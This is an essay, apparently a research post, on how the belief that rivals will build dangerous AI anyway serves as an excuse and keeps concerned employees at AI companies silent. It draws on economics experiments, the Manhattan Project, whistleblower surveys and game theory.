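Someone deciding alone knows that refusing will prevent the death (*p* = 1), so she refuses if preventing it is worth more than €10 to her. If she is in a group and thinks her refusal has a 10% chance of saving the mice (*p* = 0.1), she refuses only if saving them is worth more than €100 to her.

A few people would take the money regardless, which lowers *p* for everyone else. People who were only just willing to refuse then take the money too, which lowers *p* further. People who decided alone refused 54% of the time. If each of the other seven refused at that rate, all seven would refuse about 1.3% of the time. With *p* that low, she would have to value the mice at about €750 to turn down €10.

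From participants' choices and their estimates of *p*, Falk and colleagues calculated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if they had decided alone. They also estimated that participants considered the mice's deaths as bad, on average, as losing about €71 themselves. So most people in the groups accepted €10 each for an outcome they considered much worse than losing €10. Unlike the 12.6-point difference, both estimates depend on the model being right. With this many participants, though, chance could have produced a good part of that difference.

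A second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. People chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group made a donation. When the groups played again after learning this, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

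The participants might have been deceiving themselves, exaggerating other people's selfishness to excuse their own. To find out, the economists paid 87 outsiders for good guesses about how often a group member would be pivotal. The outsiders' guesses were much the same as the participants', though the participants were, if anything, slightly more inclined to think that their choice mattered. Both groups greatly overestimated *p*, which was about 0.22% given how often people kept the money. Participants therefore had an even better excuse than they realised, which makes it hard to accuse them of inventing it. They used a roughly true belief to excuse keeping the money, which most of them would not have done alone.

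In another part of the experiment, 240 other people chose one after another in groups of eight, and each could see what those before them had done. Among those who went first, 43.3% kept the money, about the same share as when people decided alone. Once anyone had kept it, about 95% of the people after them did the same, and only two of the thirty groups saved their donation. On the second attempt, 76.7% of the first movers kept the money. Many of them had given the first time and then seen someone after them cancel the donation.

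In both the mouse and the charity experiments, roughly 18% of participants who thought they had no chance of changing the outcome still turned the money down. They behaved like the engineer who refuses to take part in a lie even if it will be told without her.

The rules of these games suit the excuse because one selfish person is enough to cause all the harm, and a refusal achieves nothing unless seven others also refuse. This is a fair model of the fear that a single reckless company could cause a catastrophe, but a poor model of most safety work, where one employee who insists on better containment may reduce the harm a little whatever the others do. The games also leave out how people come to be in a group.

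Falk and Szech (2016), in an earlier version of *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people look for that kind of cover. Each person set the probability that a mouse would die and received that percentage of €20, so a 30% risk paid €6. More than 30% of participants chose something between certain death and certain survival, although each step away from certain death cost them money. They took longer to decide, which suggests that they felt torn. Fewer people saved their mouse for certain than when the only options were saving and killing. Some people seem willing to give up money to be unsure whether they did harm. If so, a large organisation in a crowded industry may attract people partly because their own share in the outcome is hard to see.

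### Whether other people accept it

An excuse is more useful if other people also accept it. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote him as an example of someone who sees why the argument is persuasive but rejects it.

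In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) measured how much replaceability affects outsiders' judgments of responsibility. Their online participants read about a village where each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. All three did their part and the ship was built, but the number of other villagers who could have replaced them varied by trade. Participants rated each person's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. They assigned less responsibility to people with more substitutes, and most of the drop came with the first substitute.

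The psychologists explain these judgements with a formula for the chance that a replacement would have turned up. If the possible substitutes have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of being available, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) …

With three substitutes, the chance that at least one is free to step in is 98% if each is free three quarters of the time, and 58% if each is free a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, people's judgments depended on both how many substitutes there were and how busy they were, as the formula predicts. People judged gears in a machine in much the same way, so they were probably thinking about causes rather than character.

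On this reasoning, outsiders should be least forgiving of the researchers who are hardest to replace, including those for whom companies will pay $100 million. The psychologists also cite earlier work in which people held those who made a decision more responsible than those who carried it out, possibly because the latter seem easier to replace. People would then blame a junior engineer less than a chief scientist.

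But the effects were small. In the first experiment, 18 of the 50 people who judged craftsmen were better described by a model in which replaceability didn't matter. The ships always got built, so the study measured credit, not blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to shrink in the same way, but note that people tend to blame more strongly than they praise. Replaceability may therefore excuse an employee who helped cause a disaster less than the craftsmen results suggest.

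### Whether a norm takes the excuse away

If excuses depend partly on what other people accept, a clear rule against an act might remove the excuses for it. Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported this effect in a working paper, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. When no social norm condemned a selfish act, participants were more inclined to do it if someone else could do it instead. They did not use this excuse when a norm classed the act as immoral.

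The journal version keeps the same title and question but is more cautious. In it, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. People who cite this work as proof that norms stop the excuse from working are relying on the earlier wording.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman had five buyers and five sellers trade with one another, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could make only one trade, so anyone who held back could save a donation. In another, each could make three, which left them about as much influence over the donations. In the third, any trader could make all fifteen trades in the market, so someone else could always make a trade that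 a conscientious trader refused.

The last few trades earned the buyer and seller only €0.20 to €0.60 combined, and each cost the charity €1.50. The share of participants who tried to make trades on terms like these was 16% in the one-trade market, 32% in the three-trade market, and 83% in the market where anyone could replace anyone. In that last market, trading looked the way it would if nobody cared about the vaccines.

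Ziegler and colleagues asked participants about a choice similar to trading, but outside a market: taking €1 rather than donating €1.50. Of 1,022 people, 841 called it socially inappropriate. They found trading in a market slightly more acceptable, but they disapproved of it about equally in all three markets, even though replacement greatly changed what people did.

The economists ruled out the possibility that a few unscrupulous traders had done most of the damage. They formed groups of people with similar, middling moral scruples, told them so, and got the same result. They also manipulated beliefs directly. Before a late trade, they showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had been active, and showed others figures from a session in which nobody had. Those who expected more competitors traded more themselves. Because the experimenters chose who saw which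 figures, this is better evidence that the belief causes the behaviour than a comparison between people who already held different beliefs.

In a discussion paper on the same experiment, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) added that people in the markets where traders were replaceable came to underestimate how much the others cared about acting morally, because they had seen everyone trade.

It isn't clear why a norm seemed to hold in one set of experiments and fail in another. Perhaps disapproval alone does little to stop people once they see others breaking the rule for money. Almost all AI researchers would condemn faking a safety test, but they share no rule against building frontier models. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse should work best for the decision to build and badly for faking a test. The vaccine markets suggest that competition may also wear down the rule against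 faking tests.

### Adults who weren't students

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 German adults, matched to the population, to make three choices between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. The participants chose between shirts, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. The choices were hypothetical, but one of them had real consequences for a fifth of the participants. Those who had picked the cheaper product received the difference in price, and those who had picked the greener one triggered a donation that cut emissions.

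One group got no further information. A second read neutral facts, for instance that seats were still available and that other travellers faced the same decision. A third read the same facts plus the replacement excuse that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. A fourth read a waste excuse instead, that the seat might stay empty.

The final results are in a chapter of Holzmann's (2026) dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the replacement excuse chose the ordinary shirt 7.2 percentage points more often and the flight 6.7 points more often, but not the New Zealand apples significantly more often. The waste excuse had a larger effect on all three choices, between 8.2 and 12.4 points.

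The replacement excuse did not have a significantly different effect from the neutral facts. The excuse may add very little once people know the facts, or people who learn that others face the same choice may think of the excuse themselves. If they do, an employee would hardly need to hear anyone say "someone else will build it", because news of competitors' releases would be enough.

People who read either excuse thought that more people chose the cheaper product and that choosing it was more acceptable, and they needed a smaller saving to switch to it. On average, participants had overestimated the share of selfish choices by 11 to 23 percentage points. The economists corrected that mistake a week or two later, but this did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse on purchases.

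In an experiment by Holzmann, being replaceable did not make people more supportive of a carbon price, even though such a rule would bind their replacement too. Some participants were the only buyer in a small market, while others shared the market with a second buyer who could step in if they held back. Support for the carbon price was five points lower in the shared market if the revenue went into the general state budget, and about the same if it went elsewhere. Carbon prices are unpopular for reasons that don't apply to AI, but the result counts against the hope that people who believe "someone else will do it" will naturally turn to rules for everyone.

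None of these experiments involved anyone who builds frontier AI. Apart from the German survey and the online study of shipbuilding, most participants were students, and the sums rarely exceeded €20. Larger stakes could strengthen the excuse, because a researcher who earns a fortune has more to justify. They could also weaken it, because risking a catastrophe is more serious than killing a mouse. The participants were also strangers who couldn't talk to one another or organise, as colleagues at an AI company can. Most importantly, the harm in the experiments fell on mice, patients or the climate. An AI researcher who fears human extinction expects to be among the victims, so by staying she isn't simply trading other people's welfare for her own gain. The experiments show that people act on the excuse when it is true and the harm is certain. It is unknown how strongly the excuse influences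 someone who doubts both of those things.

### When the outcome starts to look better

Besides making a person's part in the harm look smaller, the belief may make the harm itself look less serious. In what psychologists call anticipatory rationalisation, people who expect an outcome they can't control begin to judge it more favourably before it happens.

Just before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Partisans on both sides found either candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely. Gore supporters, for example, were a little less opposed to a Bush victory after reading that he would probably win. People without a strong stake in the contest didn't adjust their views, so the psychologists concluded that the change came from a need to feel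 better about the result.

Certainty seems to matter more than high probability. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a coming cut in speed limits. Those who believed it was certain came to favour it more, while those who read that there was still a small chance it would not happen became more hostile to it. If the same holds for AI, an employee told that an outcome is inevitable would tend to accept it, while one told that it is very likely would tend to resist it. Nobody has run that experiment with AI researchers.

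Laurin later surveyed people shortly before and after changes that everyone knew were coming, including San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property and Donald Trump's first inauguration. Attitudes towards these changes were more favourable just afterwards. People apparently did some of their rationalising only when the change became part of their lives. If so, people who work with powerful models every day have had more occasion to rationalise than the rest of the public.

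The 2024 survey of AI researchers can't show whether they rationalise in this way, because it doesn't establish whether belief in inevitability or enthusiasm came first. Speed limits and bottled water are easier to get used to than the prospect of extinction, and some outcomes may be too bad for anyone to like. Researchers who believe AI is coming and still put the chance of extinction at 10% have not talked themselves out of their fear. Rationalisation might still affect them less strongly, by making a risk they once thought intolerable seem like a normal part of the job.

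### Telling an excuse from a belief

A colleague who says "they would build it without us" may be giving a sincere forecast, justifying something she would want to do anyway, or both. Asking her won't settle it, because people often believe their own excuses. One check, suggested by the experiments, is to compare her forecast with those of outsiders who have nothing to gain from it. If employees of frontier developers thought rivals were much closer behind than neutral forecasters did, that would be a sign of wishful thinking. But this check can catch only distorted forecasts, and the mouse experiments show that people can also use accurate ones as excuses.

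A better test is to see what people do when the facts change. Someone who works on a dangerous technology only because a rival is building it should reconsider on learning that the rival is not. If she carries on and offers a new reason, the old one was probably never why she stayed. This test is rarely possible because feared rivals seldom drop out, though one did during the Manhattan Project.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and tried not to think about it. After the invasion of Poland, he wrote in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he persuaded himself that only the threat of a bomb in return could stop Hitler from using one. He joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. By his account, General Leslie Groves remarked over dinner there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat left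 on Christmas Eve, after James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to discuss his real reasons for leaving with his colleagues.

Rotblat wrote that many of the others had also joined mainly because of Germany, and he asked himself why they stayed. He drew his answers from conversations before he decided to leave and from much later ones. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers.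 Rotblat thought people with even these scruples were a minority. He wrote that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used, which closely matches what Bandura later described as displaced responsibility.

None of the reasons Rotblat listed was that a rival was about to build the bomb. The threat of a German bomb had brought many of these people to New Mexico, and by his account other motives were enough to keep them there when that threat disappeared. This is the pattern the test is meant to detect, but it doesn't show that everyone was using the threat as an excuse. A physicist who joined to stop Hitler could have sincerely decided in 1945 that shortening the war with Japan was also a good reason to work on the bomb. Few scientists had heard what Chadwick told Rotblat, so most of them may have still believed in the German threat for several months.

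They could not have believed in it after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, if anything faster. Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he wished he had walked away then and couldn't understand why he hadn't. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said. He was describing momentum more than an excuse, since he had no need to justify staying when nobody around him was considering leaving. Rotblat's evidence also has weaknesses, because he wrote forty years later about people whose choice he had rejected, and he could not question them at the time.

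Rivals in AI have not dropped out of the race, so nobody can yet run the same test on the people who build it. A weaker test is to ask those people what they would do if their rivals stopped, as well as whether they would support a treaty. Anyone who builds AI only because others won't stop should be willing to answer in advance. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* called for coordination, which required little sacrifice from them, but hardly any have said publicly what they would do if the race ended.

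Another sign of an excuse is a reason that keeps changing while the work continues, as the feared rival has changed from Google to China. Each threat may have been real when people named it. But if Chinese companies agreed to verified limits, a colleague who justifies building AI by pointing to China would have to choose between changing course and finding another reason, as the physicists did in 1945.

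## How the belief keeps concerned employees silent

A worried employee still has to decide whether to tell anyone her concerns, even if she has found a way to feel better about building AI. That decision depends largely on what she expects to happen if she speaks. If she thinks the outcome is already settled, she will expect that speaking up won't change it and might hurt her.

### Fear and resignation

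Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term organisational silence to management research in 2000 to explain why employees often know about a problem but don't tell the people in charge. Their explanation starts with managers who dislike bad news and assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions among themselves and leave few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees discuss what they have seen and come to share the belief that raising problems is pointless and dangerous. A new hire can learn this belief from colleagues within weeks, before she has raised a problem.

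In a paper on employees who had suffered injustice at work, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos argued that seeing speaking up as pointless and seeing it as dangerous are separate reasons for keeping quiet. Some employees object and know what they could do about it, but stay silent because they fear the consequences. Others have resigned themselves to the situation and mostly stopped thinking about alternatives. Pinder and Harlos expected resigned employees to be harder to rouse, because frightened employees are already looking for a safe moment to speak.

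The inevitability belief leads more naturally to resignation than to fear. An employee who holds it may have an approachable manager and a secure job, and may argue about AI risk over lunch every day. A promise not to punish her will change little, because she isn't holding back out of fear.

Some employees stay silent for the good of others rather than out of fear or resignation. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) added a category for this kind of silence. An AI researcher who discovers that a model can help design a weapon has a good reason to tell very few people how. Outsiders who count public complaints can't distinguish her from a colleague who has given up.

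### Speaking up is not the opposite of holding back

If fear and resignation are different problems, reducing one may not reduce the other. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) tested a similar idea in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, comparing two beliefs that employees hold about their workplace. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up can change things, and psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated.

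Researchers first combined the results of 162 earlier papers, which covered more than 50,000 people for voice (speaking up) and about 12,500 for silence. If silence were simply the absence of voice, the two would have a correlation close to −1. After correcting for measurement error, the researchers found a correlation of −0.15, so how often someone speaks up is a very poor guide to how much she is withholding. A person either speaks or stays silent on any single issue, but over several months she can raise a dozen problems while withholding a dozen others, or raise none because she has none to raise.

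Sherf and colleagues also calculated how much of the explained variation in voice and silence was due to each belief. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of it for voice and psychological safety for 28%, whereas for silence safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. *When is silence golden* (2022), a separate meta-analysis of 168 samples and 63,134 employees, also found that silence and voice have different strongest predictors.

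A meta-analysis of questionnaires can't easily show whether the belief or the behaviour came first. People who keep quiet for other reasons might tell themselves that nobody would have listened. So Sherf and colleagues also surveyed a group of employees every month for six months. The pattern held, and beliefs in one month predicted later behaviour, while behaviour did not predict later beliefs. This is decent evidence that "it wouldn't have changed anything" is not only a justification people come up with afterwards.

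The percentages divide up only the variation that the beliefs explain, which is far from all of it. The studies covered impact only on the employee's own workplace, not on an industry. They therefore bear on whether a company would listen, but not on how people react when they think their company's decision wouldn't matter anyway.

Still, the results suggest that the inevitability belief would reduce the number of concerns employees raise without making them feel unable to speak up. A company could get excellent scores when it surveys staff on whether they feel free to speak, while hearing almost nothing from them about its most important decisions. Sherf and colleagues found that silence is much more closely tied to burnout than a lack of voice is, so employees who have given up on being heard may not look unhappy.

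### When speaking is worth the cost

Suppose an employee weighs only consequences. Let *p* be the chance that speaking changes the outcome, *B* the value she places on that change, and *C* the personal cost of speaking, which could be anything from an awkward meeting to a lost career. She speaks if

*p* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose a concerned employee values changing the outcome at *B* = 100 and expects speaking up to bring her a personal loss of *C* = 5, in the same units. If she thinks her chance of changing the outcome is *p* = 0.02, the expected benefit of speaking is 2, which is less than the loss, so she stays silent. If the company halves her expected loss to 2.5 by promising not to retaliate, she still stays silent. If *p* rises to 0.1, the expected benefit is 10, and she speaks even without the promise.

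This example multiplies *p* by five and only halves *C*, so it does not prove that impact always matters more than fear. She would also have spoken if the company had cut *C* to a fifth, from 5 to 1, because her decision depends only on how *p* × *B* compares with *C*. But when *p* is zero, speaking has no value however safe it is. The inevitability belief matters so much because, taken literally, it sets *p* to zero.

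For an AI employee, *p* is the chance of meeting the company condition times the chance of meeting the industry condition, so very different pairs of chances can give the same *p*.

| Situation | Company changes course | Change matters if others carry on | *p* | *p* × *B* | *C* | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Half the personal cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
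| Managers who listen more | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Strong belief that rivals will carry on regardless | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Same belief, managers certain to listen | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | No |
| A flaw the company can fix alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 | 5 | Yes |

More responsive management helps the employee in the starting case, but not one who is convinced that rivals will carry on regardless. Even if her managers were certain to act on her concerns, the benefit of speaking up would only equal the downside, so she would have no reason to do it.

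The last row should worry a company most. It describes a concern such as weak containment or a rushed evaluation, which the employee ought to raise. But if she has spent two years telling herself that nothing anyone does at her company makes a difference, she may apply the industry figure of 0.2 to this concern too. Then *p* falls back to 0.02, and she stays silent about a fixable flaw. Nobody has measured how often this happens at AI companies, but the mistake would be easy to make because "it won't change anything" sounds the same whichever concern it is about.

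The inequality leaves out people who would speak even if they were sure of failing. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty to explain why millions of people vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election. Similarly, an employee speaks if *p* × *B* + *D* > *C*, where *D* is the value she puts on having spoken, whatever the result. If *D* is large enough, she speaks even if she believes the outcome is inevitable. The thoughts that ease guilt would presumably make *D* smaller, so the belief can discourage her by lowering both *p* and *D*.

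### The reasons people give

The largest body of evidence on why people don't report comes from American civil servants. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a report by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, draws on a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 federal employees. The board asked them what would affect their decision to report if they saw fraud, waste, illegality or a safety hazard the next day. The most common worry, at 74%, was whether they had enough proof, followed by whether the matter was serious enough. The third was the belief that nothing would be done to stop it, which 54% said would influence them to some or a great extent, and 41% said the same of the belief that nothing *could* be done. By comparison, 37% would worry about suspension, demotion or dismissal, and 39% about some other form of retaliation.

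The board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency acts on a report than about any fear for themselves. Its figures support a weaker claim, because the questionnaire had two items on the belief that reporting is futile but spread fear of punishment over at least eight, including appraisals, promotions, awards and access to training. Someone afraid of her boss might have ticked any of these, so the share of people with at least one such fear could well be above 54%.

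The board also asked what would encourage people to report. Its chart shows that 90% called it important that something would be done, against 62% for protection from reprisal. But the responses on protection add up to only 77%, which looks like a misprint. If the missing answers belong to people who called protection "somewhat important", the true figure is about 85%. The shares who chose "very important" were almost the same, at 57% for action and 59% for protection. In this survey, futility and fear mattered roughly equally, which is surprising if silence is assumed to be mostly about fear.

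People may not act as they predict they would. About 11% of the respondents had seen wrongdoing in the previous year, and roughly a third of those had not reported it to anyone. Among those who did report it and whose agency knew who they were, 44% said that nothing happened to them, 22% said that they suffered an actual reprisal, and 7% said that management gave them some credit.

Most of the wrongdoing also had little in common with AI safety concerns. Badly managed programmes made up 39% of the worst cases, and dangers to public health or safety less than 5%. Some differences suggest that the obstacles at AI companies are greater. A researcher who thinks next year's model may be uncontrollable has much less evidence to show than a civil servant with an invoice for a padded contract, and proof was already the top concern. A civil servant also can't excuse waste at the Department of Agriculture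 by arguing that a rival department would have wasted the money instead. So the 54% measures doubt about one's own organisation but almost none of the doubt about competitors that an AI employee may also have.

However, 91% of the civil servants called danger to people's lives a very important reason to report wrongdoing. An AI employee who fears for people's lives therefore has a stronger motive to report than most of the civil servants who had seen wrongdoing.

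Employees outside government seem to stay silent for similar reasons. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes fear of reprisal and a sense of futility as the main reasons for silence in every sector. It also puts the share of private-sector employees who face reprisals for reporting wrongdoing at 44%, up from 22% in 2013.

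A weakness of all these surveys is that people may say they stayed silent because nothing would have been done, when fear was the bigger reason, since blaming the boss is less embarrassing than admitting fear. Sherf and colleagues' monthly data are reassuring on this point because the researchers measured the beliefs before the behaviour, but they did not follow people with a serious danger to report.

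### Thirty people who reported anyway

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who did come forward. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They spent at least an hour and a half on each case, recording 58 facts from interviews and press reports.

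People doubted that anyone would act on their report in 40–83% of the cases and feared retaliation in 43–83%. The ranges are wide because the sources often don't show what a person was afraid of, and Beri and Baker left gaps rather than guess. Where they could tell, doubt appeared in 12 of 17 cases and fear in 13 of 18. These proportions are nearly the same, as in the federal survey.

The fears were reasonable. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, about half suffered career damage, and four received death threats. Yet at least 87% seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons, which suggests that *D* was large for most of them. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. Many had apparently lost faith in their employers but still believed that somebody could act.

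The lists include only whistleblowers who got a report out, so they can't show how these people differed from colleagues who saw the same things and said nothing. The silent colleagues may have been just as moral. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about such colleagues, but the information was too sparse to publish.

The selection probably hides some of the effect of futility. The people most convinced that nothing would be done never reported, so no list includes them, and distrust must be at least as common among everyone who sees wrongdoing as among the 30 who reported despite it. The sample also can't provide an estimate of *p*, because it leaves out most of the reports that led to no action.

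The focus on famous cases also distorts the sample. Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to named people making better news stories. Retaliation may be overrepresented for the same reason. Among federal employees whose agencies had identified them, about 36% reported a reprisal or a threat of one, well below the 57% in the sample. Moral motives also make a good story, so they may be overrepresented too. However, a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom stood to gain money from their lawsuits, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives.

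Even a successful report can fail to change the outcome. One of the 30 is David Lochridge, whom the submersible company OceanGate fired in 2018 after he warned that its vessel *Titan* was unsafe. He took his complaint to a regulator, but the *Titan* imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard.

### Engineers who raised concerns

Software engineers are closer to the staff of AI companies, and several research teams have asked them about their concerns. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from engineers and interviewed 21 of them. Most usefully, they sorted concerns by how much of the employer's business each one called into question, from a bug to a feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing.

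Raising a small concern could go very well. One engineer noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes, at a time when several cranes had been in serious accidents. His employer investigated at once and found a data entry error. An engineer at a payday lender, by contrast, objected to payday lending itself. He had no quarrel with his own task, preventing fraud, but thought that raising his objection with the founders would amount to asking them to close the company. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said. An AI researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is in much the same position.

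Some interviewees also thought that employers would easily replace them. One contractor turned down work he found unethical, then saw the company hire someone else. He wondered whether he should have accepted the contract and done it badly, the sort of deception Glover warned would be hard to keep up. But replacement wasn't certain. Another engineer was the only person on his project with serious programming skills, and he doubted that his employer could finish it after he left. A third heard that the client had cancelled his project after he resigned. Refusing sometimes worked without resigning, too. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered the update.

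Fear clearly played a part too. Interviewees mentioned families to support, debts, and visas that would force them to leave the country if they couldn't find a new job quickly. One engineer became depressed and anxious after arguing with a client and then with his manager. He said he now started most new jobs trying not to get too involved, so that it would be easier to leave. His failed attempt to speak up seems to have produced something like resignation, which he took with him to his next employer.

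The engineers volunteered because they had an ethical concern to talk about, so these accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Only one interviewee was working for a large technology company.

For *Who Speaks for Ethics*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, of whom 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues. Of the 121 in this group who answered a question about intervening, 30 (25%) said they could rarely or never do so when they noticed a problem. On another question, 31 of 116 (27%) said that sharing their views with senior colleagues had rarely or never influenced the product.

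Roughly three quarters reported having at least some influence, which is better than the interviews by Widder's team suggest. Those who gave their views more often were more likely to say that the views had an effect, with a correlation of 0.585. This could mean that people speak up more when they see results, or that speaking up repeatedly makes influence more likely, and a one-off survey can't separate the two. The respondents came from an online panel that pays people to fill in questionnaires, and the researchers recruited extra participants from groups they wanted to hear more from. The 25% who reported no influence are therefore not a reliable estimate for the software industry, let alone for frontier developers.

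Some engineers may have more influence than they think. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were already making. A developer who chooses which data to filter or which failures to log affects how dangerous a system is, even if she thinks she has no say in it.

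Formal ethics roles do not necessarily solve the problem. Ali and Christin (2023) studied people whose job was to promote ethical AI inside companies. Colleagues mostly welcomed their aims, but work that might delay a product launch was at risk of being dropped. Concerns can therefore fail to change what a company does even when nobody is hostile to them, and a promise of protection against retaliation would not fix this.

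Official procedures can also define which concerns count. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, had three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about what could go wrong with various AI products, then asked them how the conversation compared with the ones they had at work. Power differences and ideas about what was "in scope" limited what people would raise in their ordinary discussions. An employee filling in a fairness checklist has permission to say that a model is unfair, but the checklist gives her no place to question whether the company should build it. The researchers doubted that a game would change any product, though they thought it might help people find allies.

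Studies of what engineers would do, rather than what they say, give a mixed picture. *A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) found that Silicon Valley developers often face ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by Oslo researchers. Over half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company, yet 74% would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. Regret evidently doesn't lead most of them to refuse. One software founder told IT Brew that people were more afraid to object because they doubted they could find another job. When jobs were easier to find, Doteveryone's *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019) reported that British technology workers were prepared to quit when they saw harm done.

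A weak job market raises *C* for an ordinary programmer, but much less for a researcher whom several AI companies are trying to hire. If she also keeps quiet, the reason is more likely to be loyalty, the fortune she would give up, or the belief that speaking is useless than fear of unemployment. Isolation may also keep employees silent. One engineer Widder's team interviewed felt like an outcast as the only person in the office with an ethical concern. Another searched the company directory for people who cared about the same things, found some, and started a reading group.

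## How private silence makes the belief look true

The engineer who searched the company directory did so because nobody around him had mentioned a concern like his. The colleagues he found may each have thought they were alone too. An employee who says that everyone else will carry on regardless is predicting what other people will do, and they may be making the same prediction about her. If they all carry on for that reason, each of them will see the prediction come true.

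### A dilemma or a coordination problem

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes AI developers as facing a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people don't because each would lose too much by doing so. In the paper's example, developers discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make the tool perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The researchers generalised the example from conversations with developers who approached them at conferences and asked whether they should risk their jobs over work they thought unethical.

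A developer in this position wants above all to keep her job. She also wants AI to be ethical, because she lives in the society it affects. If she refuses to work on the tool, she alone suffers for it, and her replacement finishes the tool.

Strümke and colleagues see the same dilemma between companies, since a company that takes on the burden of acting ethically alone may fall behind its competitors. They want to solve the problem among developers first, because a company that couldn't find anyone willing to do unethical work would no longer face the dilemma. Nearly all developers would have to refuse for this to work, and companies need fewer willing people as models do more of the work. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

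The term "social dilemma" covers two situations that need different remedies. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to stop building something dangerous. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, and the same numbers apply to B with the roles reversed.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4 | 0 |
| A continues | 5 or 3 | 2 |

A's best choice depends on what A gains from being the only one still building. If that is worth 5, each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that B is willing to stop makes continuing more attractive to A. If being the only builder is worth 3, A does best by matching B's choice. Economists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

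In the stag hunt, let *q* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will stop. Stopping is then worth 4*q* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). A should stop whenever

*q* > 2/3.

Even if both companies think stopping together is the best possible result, both will continue as long as each thinks the other is only 50% likely to stop. The belief that the other will build it anyway is then true only because both of them hold it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation would require *q*, the probability that the other company stops, to be greater than 2. That is impossible, so no amount of reassurance is enough and only some form of enforcement can help.

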